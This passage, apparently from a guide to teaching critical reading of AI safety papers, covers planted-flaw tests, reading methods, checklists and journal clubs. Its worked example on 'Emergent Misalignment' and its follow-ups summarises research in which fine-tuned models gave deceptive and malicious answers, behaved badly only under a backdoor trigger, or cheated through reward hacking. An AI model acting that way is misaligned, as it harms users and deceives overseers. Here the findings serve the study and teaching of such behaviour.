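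Now suppose a second reader, Ben, has learned a stock of common complaints and makes them about every paper: the sample is too small, the baselines are weak, the test data may have leaked into training, the claims in the abstract are too strong. In a paper full of flaws, many of these will be true. Say he also lists 12 criticisms, of which seven match planted flaws, three are otherwise valid and two are wrong. His hit rate is 88% and his valid share is 83%, so he beats Ana on both measures without reading very carefully.

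Ben's weakness shows when he reads a version of the paper in which the testers have repaired all eight flaws, so that the sample is large enough, the baselines are strong, and so on. If Ana still raises one of the eight objections and Ben raises six, their false-alarm rates are 1/8 and 6/8. Subtracting false alarms from hits gives Ana 5/8 − 1/8, or 50 percentage points, and Ben 7/8 − 6/8, or 12.5. Ana is much better than Ben at telling a flawed paper from a sound one.

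Reading one version of a paper affects how a student reads the other, so the test needs two papers. Half the class reads the flawed version of paper A and the clean version of paper B, and the other half gets the reverse. The papers will differ in difficulty, but this evens out when the teacher compares the whole class's average on the flawed versions with its average on the clean ones.

Eight flaws are too few to grade an individual. If Ana had a 62.5% chance of spotting each flaw, independently of the others, she would average five, but luck would typically move her score by about 1.4 flaws in either direction, so a score of four or six would be unsurprising. In a class of 25 people like her, luck would move the average by only about 0.3 flaws. A programme can use a test of this size to see whether a class has improved, but shouldn't use it to decide who passes.

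The hit rate also gives a fatal flaw and a misprint equal weight, although ranking flaws by severity is one of the five component tasks. The simplest fix is to have readers mark the three most serious problems on their list, then to check whether the fatal flaws are among them. Readers should also give a verdict on the main claim and say what would change it, because someone can find seven flaws and still wrongly believe the paper.

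### Rubrics for written critiques

A rubric can cover qualities of a critique that a count of flaws leaves out. The Review Quality Instrument, which the *BMJ* trial used, has eight questions, each scored from 1 to 5. Seven concern particular aspects of a review, including whether the reviewer discussed the importance and originality of the research, its strengths and weaknesses, and the authors' interpretation of the results. They also cover whether the reviewer was constructive and backed up comments with examples from the paper. The eighth rates the review as a whole.

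A rater could fill in most of this without checking whether the reviewer was right. A polite, well-organised review that discusses the methods at length but misses the fatal flaw could score well. When researchers compared editors' ratings of 124 reviewers with the number of flaws those reviewers found in a fictitious manuscript, the correlation was 0.53. The ratings therefore partly reflected the ability to find flaws, but the number of flaws found left about 70% of the variation in ratings unexplained.

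Raters also disagree. *Development and Validation of a Scoring Rubric for Editorial Evaluation of Peer-review* notes that earlier attempts to get editors to score reviews consistently had only modest success, and argues that some of the disagreement reflects real differences in what experts value. One mentor may care most about experimental controls and another about whether the question was worth asking. These differences may be healthy in a discussion, but they make test scores less consistent. A programme can reduce the problem by having two people mark each critique and averaging their scores, as the *BMJ* trial did.

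A rubric is useful for feedback, because a comment such as "you never said which flaw mattered most" helps a trainee more than a score of 5 out of 8. To measure progress, a programme should use the rubric alongside a planted-flaw test. Wong and colleagues had the materials for both, since each of their practice papers contained ten deliberate errors, but their main comparison used a knowledge test and the Review Quality Instrument rather than the number of errors trainees found.

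### Predicting results

Asking readers to predict results tests them without an expert's answer key. The teacher shows them the method of an experiment, hides the result, and asks how likely a particular outcome is. In the lie-detector example, the question might be whether the probe will be right more than 70% of the time on lies that nobody asked for. The same approach works with completed replication attempts whose outcomes the readers don't know.

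A common way to mark such predictions is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A reader who gives 80% to something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, but scores 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't happen. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. The score therefore penalises overconfidence heavily, which is useful in a class where people like to sound certain.

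A prediction test needs many questions to detect skill. A person who guesses on 20 yes/no questions has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right, so a score of 15 would be decent evidence of skill. But someone who is right 65% of the time would reach 15 only about one time in four, so most people with that much skill would fall short.

Published results also make poor prediction questions unless the teacher selects them carefully. Authors mostly publish methods that beat their baselines, so "the new method wins" is usually right. Even a correct prediction doesn't show that the trainee understands the evidence. A trainee could correctly predict 94% for the lie detector and never notice that the probe was detecting the instruction. Predicting results probably tests a trainee's sense of what tends to work, which matters for choosing projects, more than their ability to check a claim.

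*Tampered ML* (2026), which falls between prediction and planted-flaw exercises, is a benchmark of machine-learning experiments at the proposal stage, before any results. Each item has a description of the research context, a proposal taken from a real paper, an altered proposal with a flaw, and an explanation of the flaw. Its creators use it to test language models, but a facilitator could give trainees a similar pair of proposals and ask which experiment they would run and why. The proposals are shorter than papers, so a class could get through several in an hour.

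### Building a test for machine-learning papers

No validated test of appraisal seems to exist for people who read machine-learning papers. Validating one would require showing at least that markers agree on the scores and that experienced researchers do better than newcomers. Medicine's tests have that evidence, but recent work with altered machine-learning papers mostly tests how well language models can review.

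A programme can still build a usable test in a few days of staff time. It should start with a sound paper that participants won't recognise, ideally a colleague's unpublished draft, since a published one is easy to look up. Two experienced researchers read it first and list its real flaws, so that they can repair them or add them to the answer key. They then write a flawed version. For the lie-detector paper, the eight changes could be these:

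| Clean version | Flawed version | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The authors also test the probe on lies that nobody asked for | This test is missing | Could sink the claim |
| Test questions differ from training questions | A third of the test questions also appear in training | Could sink the claim |
| The authors choose the probe's settings on a separate set of answers | They choose the settings that do best on the 200 test answers | Serious |
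| They compare the probe with a simple classifier that sees only the text of the answers | This comparison is missing | Serious |
| They decide which answers to exclude before running the probe | They drop 30 "ambiguous" answers after seeing its mistakes | Serious |
| They report all five training runs | They report only the best run | Moderate |
| The abstract names the one chatbot they tested | The abstract refers to language models in general | Moderate |
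| The text and the table both give 94% | The table gives 91% | Minor |

Wong and colleagues created their errors by breaking published guidelines on what a medical paper should report. Testers in machine learning could do the same with the checklists that conferences give authors.

Testers have to make each change throughout the paper. If they delete a control experiment from the methods but leave it in an appendix, readers will find an inconsistency rather than a missing control. *Tampered ML* checks that the altered version differs from the original experiment, that the item contains all the information a reader needs, and that the writing doesn't give the alteration away. A colleague who hasn't seen the original can make similar checks in an hour or so. It also helps to avoid a glaring error, because a blatant flaw might draw attention away from a subtle one, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers*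 warns.

The testers then do the same for a second paper, so that every participant can read one flawed and one clean version. Participants get a fixed time, perhaps 90 minutes per paper, and the same instructions: list every problem, mark the three most serious, give a verdict on the main claim, and say what would change that verdict. The instructions shouldn't reveal how many flaws there are or which paper is clean.

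Whoever runs the test should supervise it, or at least decide whether participants may use a language-model assistant. Litvak's best AI system caught 71% of the planted errors, more than twice the share that the *BMJ* reviewers found. The papers and errors were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a take-home test could easily measure the chatbot's ability rather than the participant's.

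Two markers then score the critiques without knowing who wrote them or whether they come from before or after the course. They compare their scores on the first few critiques and agree on what counts as a match. For example, a reader who writes "the probe may only have learned to spot the instruction" should get the point for the missing test on unprompted lies, even if they don't name the missing experiment, but a reader who writes only "the evaluation is weak" shouldn't.

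Before relying on the scores, the programme should try the test on a few newcomers, recent graduates and established researchers. If the researchers don't clearly beat the newcomers, the test is measuring something other than appraisal skill, or the flaws are too easy or too obscure. The Berlin Questionnaire's developers made this comparison with 266 people, many more than a single safety cohort can supply, so several programmes would need to share a test to validate it properly. Litvak and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* have both released their lists of papers and planted errors. A programme could give some of these to its participants now and add the missing controls itself.

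## Reading methods and checklists for one reader

Trainees do most of their reading alone, and much of the published advice on reading papers is meant to save them time. This is useful because nobody can keep up with the literature, but reading faster doesn't necessarily make someone better at judging papers. Three-pass reading and Nanda's advice to read a few papers deeply mainly help a reader decide where to spend effort. The CREATE method from biology teaching and the various checklists are more about what to do with a paper once the reader has decided to take it seriously.

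### Three-pass reading

Keshav (2016), in *How to Read a Paper*, describes a method he had used for many years as a computer scientist. The reader goes through a paper up to three times, more thoroughly each time, and can stop after any pass.

| Pass | Time | What the reader does | What the reader can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 to 10 minutes | Reads the title, abstract, introduction, headings and conclusions; glances at the mathematics and references | Answer the "five Cs" and decide whether to go on |
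| Second | Up to an hour for an experienced reader | Reads with more care but skips details such as proofs; studies the figures; notes questions, unknown terms and references to follow up | Summarise the paper and its main evidence for someone else |
| Third | Many hours for a beginner, more than an hour or two for an experienced reader | Tries to re-create the work from the authors' assumptions, then compares the result with the paper | Reconstruct the paper from memory and name its strengths, weaknesses and hidden assumptions |

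The five Cs are category (what type of paper it is), context (which other work it relates to), correctness (whether its assumptions appear valid), contributions and clarity. Only correctness concerns whether the paper might be wrong, and readers have to judge it before studying any figures, so at that stage they can catch only papers that are obviously bad.

In the second pass, Keshav tells readers to check that graphs have properly labelled axes and that results have error bars. This mostly catches carelessness. The invented lie-detector paper could pass this check and still have its main flaw.

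Most of the critical reading therefore happens in the third pass. A reader who puts the lie-detector paper aside and plans the experiment themselves has to decide how to make a chatbot lie. The obvious way is to tell it to lie, and a reader who thinks of this has a fair chance of wondering whether the probe could be detecting the instruction instead of the lie. Planning the experiment is a practical way to search for missing warrants, the unstated reasons that expert readers of proofs seemed to look for.

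However, Keshav considers the second pass enough for papers that interest the reader but lie outside their speciality, and almost every paper lies outside a newcomer's speciality. A trainee who follows this advice strictly will get plenty of practice at summarising papers but very little at appraising them. A programme that teaches the method should assign some third passes and set aside most of a day for each.

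The method also assumes a conventionally structured paper. When the Open University's course writers applied the five Cs to Keshav's own article as an exercise, they found no conclusion to read and struggled to complete the first pass. Forum posts may also lack an abstract and references. If the abstract is missing, the reader can write one as part of the first pass.

Keshav extends the method to surveying an unfamiliar field, which is close to what a trainee does in the week before choosing a project. The reader finds three to five recent, highly cited papers, gives each a first pass, and reads their related-work sections to look for a recent survey. If there isn't one, they look for citations and author names that the papers share, check what those researchers and the main conferences have published lately, and give the resulting set two passes. This will find popular work, some of which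 may be a fad, so a trainee should also ask someone which of the papers still matter.

### The three passes on "Emergent Misalignment"

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) is a good practice paper because its main claim is surprising and much of the paper consists of attempts to rule out more ordinary explanations. Several groups have since followed up on the result.

In the first pass, the reader learns that researchers fine-tuned chatbots, which means they trained finished models further on a small set of examples. The examples taught the models to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and said that AI should enslave humans.

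The category is an experiment on existing models, and the context includes research on jailbreaking, or getting a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. The main contribution is the claim that training a model in one narrow bad habit can make it broadly misaligned, meaning that it acts against people's interests across many topics. Under correctness, the reader might note that the claim depends on how "broadly" was measured. According to the abstract, the models also often behaved normally, and there is no full explanation yet. Someone who works on an unrelated topic could stop here, knowing the claim but having little reason yet to believe it.

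On the second pass, the reader looks at the numbers. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight questions the authors had picked, while the original model never did. On a larger set of questions registered in advance, the rate was about 6%. Anyone who quotes the 20% should also quote the 6%, because hand-picked questions can overstate how common a behaviour is. Both figures are far above zero, so the reader next works out what could have caused the misaligned answers. The authors trained several other models for comparison.

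| Comparison | What the authors changed | What happened | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | The model learned to give secure answers to coding requests | Almost no misaligned answers | Any fine-tuning on code does this |
| Educational | The answers contained the same insecure code, but users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security class | Almost no misaligned answers | Insecure code is harmful to train on, whatever the context |
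| Jailbroken | The model learned to comply with harmful requests | It complied far more often, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions | The model has merely lost its habit of refusing |
| Backdoor | The model wrote insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared | It was misaligned about half the time with the trigger, and almost never without it | The training damaged the model's behaviour across the board |

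The educational comparison is the most informative of these. The code is identical, so the difference must come from the requests around it. The authors suggest that a model that secretly adds flaws to a user's program learns something about what sort of assistant it is, while a model that helps a teacher doesn't. A reader who gets this far can defend the main claim to a colleague, which is Keshav's goal for the second pass.

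In the third pass, the reader plans the study themselves and has to decide how to tell whether an answer is misaligned. In the paper, GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Answers scoring below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned, and those scoring below 50 for coherence were left out. A reader might worry about how leaving out many incoherent answers affects the percentages, or whether GPT-4o mistakes a dark joke for a threat. Reading fifty of the answers would help settle both questions.

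A subtler worry is that the model in the educational comparison may have become misaligned only in conversations that mention a class or some other harmless purpose, just as the backdoored model misbehaved only after its trigger. The requests in that comparison mention such a purpose, but the test questions don't. To check, the reader could add the same wording to the test questions. If misalignment then appeared, it would mean that giving a good reason had hidden the misalignment rather than prevented it, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the trick as a safety measure.

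From the paper alone, a reader can fairly conclude that the effect is real in GPT-4o, that neither insecure code as such nor lost refusals can explain it, and that its cause is unknown. If the effect had not appeared with other kinds of training data, the claim would have narrowed to something about code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, found it with other data, including bad medical advice, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Their models also gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% for an earlier open model, so discarded answers are much less of a concern.

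*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) traced the behaviour to internal features associated with villainous characters, and found that a few hundred harmless training examples largely reversed it. Turner's group showed that a model could learn only the narrow bad habit, but that this solution was in some sense less efficient and less stable than becoming bad in general. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) found a similar effect in models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misalignment, much as the security class had.

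A teacher can use this sequence as a rough answer key. Trainees read the 2025 paper, write down which follow-up experiment would most change their minds, and then check whether anyone ran it.

### CREATE

CREATE stands for Consider, Read, Elucidate hypotheses, Analyze and interpret the data, and Think of the next Experiment. Hoskins, Lopatto and Stevens (2011), in *The C.R.E.A.T.E. Approach to Primary Literature*, describe a semester-long biology course built on it. Students read a series of papers from one laboratory in the order in which it did the research, and produce something at every step:

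- **Consider:** draw a concept map of the introduction, showing how its ideas and variables relate, and list topics to review.
- **Read:** look up unfamiliar words, annotate the figures, and sketch a cartoon of the experiment behind each figure or table.
- **Elucidate hypotheses:** write down the hypothesis or question that each figure tests, and give the figure a new title in plain words.
- **Analyze:** fill in a template for each figure that tracks the logic of the experiment, decide what the data mean, and then map the whole paper with the figures as its nodes.
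- **Think of the next experiment:** design two different follow-up studies and sketch one for the class.

The teacher removes the title, authors, abstract and discussion beforehand. *Teaching the process of science with primary literature* (Smith and Paradise, 2022) describes an adaptation of CREATE for ecology courses in which the teacher also hands the paper out in pieces, so that students interpret the data before the authors' conclusions can influence them.

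CREATE's order is nearly the opposite of Keshav's first pass, in which the reader learns the paper's conclusions before seeing any evidence. Keshav's order is better for deciding whether to read a paper at all, because drawing cartoons of every figure takes too long to do for every preprint. For practising appraisal, there is a good argument for CREATE's order. A trainee who has read that probes can detect lying will tend to interpret the results as lie detection. One who sees only the method and the 94% has to work out what the number measures, and may well write "the probe tells apart two sets of instructions".

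A lone reader can do much of this if a colleague cuts up the PDF, although this won't work for a paper as well known as "Emergent Misalignment". Other parts of the class need more people. Students sit on mock grant panels that choose the best of the proposed experiments, and they email questions to the papers' authors, 60% to 75% of whom reply.

CREATE gives students thorough practice in tracing claims to evidence, and the next experiment they propose often tests a rival explanation. But none of its five steps requires them to rank the paper's flaws or judge its main claim. A safety programme should add both tasks at the end, after giving trainees the withheld discussion section so they can compare its conclusions with their own.

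### Little effort on most papers, a lot on a few

Nanda recommends putting minimal effort into most papers and a great deal into a handful, which he calls a barbell strategy. For most papers, he suggests skimming a summary or the abstract, usually with a chatbot's help. He tells newcomers to read at least one paper carefully and in full, write their own summary, and be able to explain why the paper exists and what problem it addresses.

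Reading selectively makes better use of limited time than giving every paper equal attention. Suppose a trainee has 20 hours to read around a topic before choosing a project, and finds 24 relevant papers. Dividing the time evenly gives each paper 50 minutes, which is enough for most of a second pass but not for a third. Giving every paper a ten-minute first pass and the best four a further hour each takes eight hours, which leaves 12 for re-creating one or two papers in detail. Only the second plan leaves time to look for hidden assumptions in the papers the trainee is most likely to build on.

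Choosing those papers is difficult, since experts rely on years of experience to discard the rest. Nanda offers newcomers his own choices in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, from mid-2024, and for some papers he specifies which sections to read. He recommends reading the first two sections of *Toy Models of Superposition* closely and skimming most of the rest, which he finds "very cool" but not obviously applicable to real models. He says he got a lot of value from thinking about and replicating the result of another well-known paper, on how a small model identifies who receives an object in a sentence, but he is less sure that a close reading of the paper itself is worth the effort.

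Lists like this give newcomers some of an expert's judgement, but they go out of date. In the same list, Nanda called sparse autoencoders one of the most promising tools in the field. A little over a year later, he warned newcomers against small refinements to them. A mentor who hands out a reading list should date it and say why each paper is on it, so that trainees can tell when the reason no longer holds.

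Deep reading also makes a bad choice of paper worse, because a trainee can become attached to a paper after spending 12 hours on it. I would be wary of a reading plan with no point at which the trainee may drop the paper.

### Evidence that the methods work

Keshav bases three-pass reading on his own experience and reports no test of it. The method is sensible, but a programme that wants to claim it improves judgement would have to show this itself. It could, for example, compare the planted-flaw test scores of trainees who use the method with those of trainees who read however they like for the same number of hours. Nanda's barbell approach is also based on experience, mostly with people he has mentored.

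CREATE has been evaluated several times, and its results look less impressive as the comparisons get fairer. Hoskins and her colleagues surveyed students in seven classes at the City College of New York on the first and last days of the course. Across 155 completed pairs of surveys, self-ratings rose on all six scales, by 0.74 to 1.00 standard deviations of the individual changes. Dividing by the standard deviation of the students' scores instead, as for an ordinary standardised difference, gives gains of about 0.9 to 1.2, which is very large.

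But these are self-ratings, and there was no control group. Students would probably have felt more confident after 14 weeks of reading journal articles with any method. *Testing CREATE at Community Colleges*, a study of courses in seven regions of the United States, goes further and reports gains in critical thinking and experimental design, but it also compares students before and after the course.

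In *The CREATE Method Does Not Result in Greater Gains in Critical Thinking*, Segura-Totten and Dalman (2013) taught an adapted version of CREATE in a required cell biology class and compared it with less structured discussion of papers. Both groups improved in critical thinking, but the CREATE students did not improve significantly more, and the two groups reported similar learning gains. The obvious interpretation is that students benefit from working through papers with a teacher and that the particular steps add little.

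A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the methods are equally effective, and an adapted version in a required class may be weaker than the original elective. Hoskins and Kenyon (2014) published a response, *Letter to the Editor*, in the same journal, so the question was contested at the time. Later results are mixed. When teachers with minimal training taught a short CREATE module, their students gained confidence but no transferable skill in analysing data. This is a concern for safety programmes, which would probably also use a short version with facilitators new to the method.

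The most favourable comparison comes from Goodwin, Shapiro and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Research Narratives to Reveal the Big Picture*. They added a sixth step, a "synthesis map" that ties the paper's findings into one story. Students taught this way interpreted and communicated papers better than students who had taken the same courses before the change, especially on methods, hypotheses and the overall narrative. One strength of the study is that the researchers marked students' work with a rubric instead of relying on how students felt. However, the earlier students may have differed in other ways, and the rubric gave marks for skills that students practise directly in the new steps.

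*A comparison of discussion-based methods (CREATE) for improving scientific literacy* (Kroiss and Knight, 2012) found gains from CREATE over standard discussion. It acknowledges that the CREATE students had an extra worksheet and may have spent longer on the reading, which could explain some of the benefit. The CREATE classes also spent more time discussing a study's merits and implications and less on explaining its methods. Even if the worksheet helps only by making people read the paper properly before they arrive, a reading group may find it worth using.

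### Checklists for authors and for readers

Some checklists remind authors what to put in a paper, and others help a reader decide whether to believe it. Confusing the two kinds causes trouble because a paper can report everything an author's checklist requires and still be wrong.

Authors fill in the NeurIPS paper checklist and submit it with their paper. The 2025 version has 16 questions, on topics such as limitations, experimental details, error bars, computing resources, ethics and the use of language models. Authors answer each with yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" is not by itself grounds for rejection. The completed list is useful to readers as an index, since the justifications often point to the section with the error bars or the limitations. But authors are assessing their own work and can be wrong in good faith, as the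 lie-detector team would be if they answered yes to the question of whether the abstract accurately reflects the paper's scope.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is more useful to readers. It has 32 questions, with guidelines, for scientific research that uses machine learning. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on the list, which they intend for referees as well as authors. A whole module is about data leakage, in which information that a model shouldn't have gets into its training or test data. It covers whether the training and test data are properly separate and whether the model's inputs are legitimate for the task. In the lie-detector paper, the check on inputs would direct a reader to the instruction in the chatbot's input. Another module, on generalisability, would prompt a reader to ask about lies that nobody requested.

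REFORMS fits the lie detector well because a probe is a predictive model with a test set. It fits "Emergent Misalignment" less well because the hard questions there are about control conditions and how to judge a chatbot's answers. One list is unlikely to cover everything from interpretability to governance.

Course templates require less work and are easier to use. Tufts' *Reading papers & writing summaries* (2023), written for a cloud-computing course, has students read a paper in four passes, for the general idea, the problem and approach, the evaluation, and the improvement on earlier work. They then write a page on the problem, the approach, what they learned and how to improve the paper, plus any extra questions set for that class. The guide warns that statements in papers may be wrong, but tells students to focus on what is interesting and novel because it is easy to criticise research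 for what it leaves out.

That is a reasonable correction for a class that tends to find fault, but none of the standing questions covers whether the evidence supports the main claim. Tufts reserves that question for more advanced readers, advising them to identify the research question, decide whether the evaluation answers it and for which settings, and compare their conclusion with the paper's. A safety programme could use the same template but put that advice first.

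### What happened when novices used a checklist

The best evidence on checklists comes from medicine, and it concerns complete reporting more than sound conclusions. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2019) tested COBPeer, an online tool that takes reviewers through the main items of CONSORT, a standard for what the report of a randomised trial should contain. The researchers recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed such a report, gave them short online training, and had each check one manuscript that had been through a journal's usual peer review. Two experienced reviewers' assessments served as the correct answers.

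The novices with the tool correctly classified an average of 6.39 of the nine items per manuscript, compared with 5.03 for the usual peer review. They caught 86% of the incompletely reported CONSORT items, while the usual reviewers caught 20%. They also noticed 61% of the cases in which authors had switched the trial's main outcome, compared with 11% for the usual reviewers. These results are encouraging for a programme made up mostly of newcomers.

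The novices also raised more false alarms, criticising 39% of the CONSORT items that were fine, against 23% for the usual reviewers. They still score far higher if we subtract false alarms from hits, as in planted-flaw tests, at 47 percentage points against −3. This comparison somewhat overstates the tool's benefit, because journals hadn't asked their reviewers to comment on every item, and a reviewer who ignored a poorly described detail may have had more important things to say.

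A programme can reasonably conclude from the study that a checklist helps beginners notice the omissions it names, which is useful because omissions seem to be among the hardest flaws to find. The study doesn't show that anyone became a better reader. It wasn't a randomised trial of teaching, and the novices had just been trained, had the checklist in front of them, and weren't tested again without it.

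Checklists don't help much in judging how serious a flaw is. A reader who goes down a list for the lie-detector paper puts the same cross beside the error bars as beside the missing test on unprompted lies. The habit can also produce reviewers like Ben, with his stock complaints. A list also can't cover every flaw. No general checklist is likely to include the question of whether a harmless reason for insecure code prevents misalignment or only hides it, because that question makes sense only to someone who has thought about this experiment.

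Both problems are smaller if the checklist comes last. Using only the paper, the reader first writes down the main claim, the best rival explanation and an experiment that would tell them apart. They then go through the checklist to catch what they missed. Beside each problem, they write what the claim would become if the problem were real. For example, they might write "about 94%, give or take three points" beside "no error bars", and "the probe may not detect lies at all" beside "no test on unprompted lies". After that, it is usually obvious how to rank the problems. If a trainee can't work out how a problem would change the claim, they can ask a mentor about it.

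## Running a journal club

Someone who reads a paper alone can't tell which flaws they have missed. In a journal club, they can compare their verdict with other readers' and may have to defend it. Several randomised trials, all in health care, have tested journal clubs as a way to teach appraisal, and the gains were smaller than the clubs' popularity would suggest.

Journal clubs began as a way to share expensive journals, not to teach appraisal. Akhund and Kadir (2006), in *Do community medicine residency trainees learn through journal club?*, trace the first formal club to McGill University in 1875, where William Osler organised group purchases. Many clubs still exist mainly to keep members up to date, and a good summary from one person is enough for that. Cetnar (2021), in *Model for implementation of a modern journal club*, reports that as many as 42% of clubs have no well-defined goals.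 If an organiser hasn't decided whether the club is for keeping up to date or practising appraisal, members will probably present summaries, because they are easier to prepare than critiques.

### Setting up the club

Newcomers often can't choose papers well because they can't yet tell which are worth an hour of the group's time. Cetnar suggests that experienced members offer the presenter a few acceptable papers, or assign a strong paper and a weak one together. A safety group could pair the invented lie-detector paper with one whose authors did test their probe on lies the model hadn't been told to tell. The strong paper shows what a proper control looks like, and discussing it reveals which members make the same complaints about every paper. The organiser shouldn't say in advance which paper is stronger.

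Members can choose the topics. Wenke, Thomas and colleagues (2018) tested a structured journal club format with Australian health workers in *The effectiveness and feasibility of TREAT (Tailoring Research Evidence and Theory)*. The clubs began with a session to agree on topics that interested all members, and participants said this kept them engaged.

Cetnar says discussion works best with five to 15 people. Hospital clubs most often meet monthly, and *Implementing a successful journal club in an anesthesiology residency program* warns that interest may fade if clubs meet too often. But a ten-week fellowship with a monthly club would have only two or three meetings, so a training programme needs a weekly one. Akhund and Kadir describe a club at a university in Pakistan that had met weekly for six years, with more than 95% of trainees attending. Attendance was compulsory, and the presenter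 bought everyone breakfast.

Members need the paper early. *From Learning to Decision-Making* (Ismail, Al Khansa and colleagues, 2017) describes a Saudi hospital club where the moderator sends the paper out one to two weeks ahead and then works through it one to one with the presenter. Junior members also get a separate session of 30 to 60 minutes on the study's design. This is a lot of work for one paper, but a safety programme with participants from different backgrounds could use the extra session to explain, for example, what a linear probe is, so that the main meeting doesn't become a tutorial.

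Everyone else should write something too. Half a page is enough for the central claim, the best rival explanation, the most serious flaw and an estimate of how likely the claim is to hold up. If members send this to the moderator the evening before, the moderator can plan the discussion around their disagreements.

The presenter shouldn't also have to lead the discussion. According to the anaesthesiology paper, satisfaction is higher in journal clubs where a trained leader chooses the articles and directs the discussion. When the goal is to appraise a paper, the leader should ideally have worked on its topic, because experienced scientists often take papers outside their own field on trust.

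Most clubs record only what they read and who presented it. The coordinator of the Pakistani club kept such a record, and teachers and senior trainees also marked each presenter on a form with ten headings. A more useful record would include each member's verdict on the paper before and after the discussion, and the evidence that would change it. Six months later, someone may have run an experiment that provides that evidence, and the group can check whose verdict was right.

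### One presenter or seven roles

In the usual format, one member presents a paper and the others listen and ask questions. It needs little organising, and the presenter usually gets to know the paper well. But each member presents only once or twice a term. In *Role-Playing Paper-Reading Seminars*, Jacobson and Raffel (2021) say that the audience soon loses interest, and that making everyone ask a question doesn't help for long. Students learn to ask questions like "How efficient is this method?", which they can ask about almost any paper without reading it. Presenters notice that nobody is listening closely, and then prepare little more than a summary.

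Jacobson and Raffel, who teach computer science, use an alternative format. Everyone reads the same paper, but each student takes one of seven roles, which rotate from week to week.

| Role | Task | What it makes the reader do |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific peer reviewer | Write a full conference-style review and recommend acceptance or rejection | Commit to a verdict and justify it |
| Archaeologist | Find an older paper that influenced this one and a newer paper that cites it | Work out what is new, and what later researchers made of it |
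| Academic researcher | Propose a follow-up project that only this paper's success makes possible | Think through what follows if the result is true |
| Industry practitioner | Pitch a product that uses the method, with at least one good and one bad effect | Consider whether the method would work in ordinary use |
| Hacker | Write a small or simplified version of the method and demonstrate it | Find the steps that the authors left out |
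| Private investigator | Look into one author's career and motives, perhaps by writing to them | Look for context outside the paper |
| Social impact assessor | Compare the effects on society that the authors mention with those they omit | Judge whether the result matters, and to whom |

Of the seven roles, only the reviewer has to judge whether the paper is good enough. The academic researcher has to assume that the paper succeeded, and the industry practitioner has to make a convincing case for the method. Both are good exercises for a group that likes finding fault. A club that wants practice in appraisal could instead ask the academic researcher to propose the experiment most likely to disprove the main claim. For the lie detector, that would probably be a test on unprompted lies.

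An author's employers and degrees are a poor guide to whether the experiment worked, so the participant playing private investigator would do better to read what other sources say about the paper.

Jacobson used the format with 10 to 20 students in 110-minute classes. One or two students were hackers, most other roles had two students each, and the rest were reviewers or archaeologists. Students gave no formal presentations and spoke from their seats as the conversation reached them. If all the reviewers agreed, the teacher could argue the other side to make them justify their views. Raffel had 26 students, so he put them in small groups that presented in alternate classes. Students who weren't presenting submitted a question and an alternative title for the paper.

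Raffel's class had some problems. He let students vote on the papers, and several of the chosen papers covered the same ground. The social impact role began as an "Ethicist from the Future", and most students gave much the same answer whatever the paper, often about an apocalypse. Raffel tried merging it with the practitioner's role, but few students thought seriously about harms. Students in the hacker role wanted to know their week in advance because writing a demonstration takes much longer than the other roles' work. At the end, students told Raffel that they would have liked to hear his opinion more often.

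Jacobson and Raffel support the format with their own impressions and favourable comments from course evaluations. They acknowledge that graduate students who choose an advanced course may do well in any format. They expect the format to work in journal clubs too, but had tried it only in formal courses. Other courses have still adopted it. Stanford CS324's *Paper discussions* uses panels of four or five students with roles, and a University of Washington course adds an area chair, the person who oversees reviewers at a conference, to moderate. *Role Playing Discussion* (2025), from a course on evaluating machine learning, explains that the instructor dropped a single-presenter plan because Jacobson and Raffel's argument was convincing. Their argument is good, but a test of students' appraisal skill would be better evidence that the format works.

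### Summaries, deference and unread papers

Hospital clubs also drift towards summary. Lizarondo, Grimmer-Somers and colleagues (2012), in *Does journal club membership improve research evidence uptake*, describe traditional clubs in which the presenter picks an article more or less at random and summarises it from its own results and conclusions. Most presenters don't examine the article's quality because they don't know how. The organiser can limit summarising by allowing only a few minutes for it and leaving out the conclusions. Cetnar suggests that members discuss the paper's questions before they hear its findings, much as students do in CREATE.

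Deference is harder to deal with because the senior person usually knows more. If a team leader opens by calling the paper solid, a trainee who suspects that the probe is detecting the instruction has to contradict their boss with a half-formed idea, and many will keep quiet. Cetnar notes that junior doctors can feel intimidated in journal clubs, and participants in the TREAT trial found appraising the paper as a group less stressful than having the presenter defend a prepared appraisal. But Raffel's students missed their teacher's opinion, so senior members shouldn't stay silent. They can speak last, after everyone has written down a verdict.

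An extra problem in AI safety is that the paper's author may be a mentor on the same programme or a friend of the team leader. It is sensible to start with papers by people no participant hopes to work for.

Unread papers came up 23 times in TREAT participants' comments. Busy people don't have time to read them in advance, and some participants suggested setting aside reading time during the session. A group could spend the first 20 minutes of a longer meeting reading a short paper in silence, or the organiser could assign just the methods and two figures. The note due the evening before also helps if it has to refer to something specific in the paper, since someone who has read only the title could write "The sample is small".

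### A timetable for one hour

*Discussion class format*, a course based on Jacobson and Raffel's design, gives each role about seven minutes to present and three for questions. All seven roles would take 70 minutes, before any general discussion, so an hour-long club has time for perhaps three. The timetable below is for about eight people, with the roles rotating between meetings.

| Minutes | What happens | Who speaks |
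|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The moderator reads out the range of verdicts from the written notes, without names | Moderator |
| 5–12 | A summary of the claim, the method and the main result, without the authors' conclusions | Presenter |
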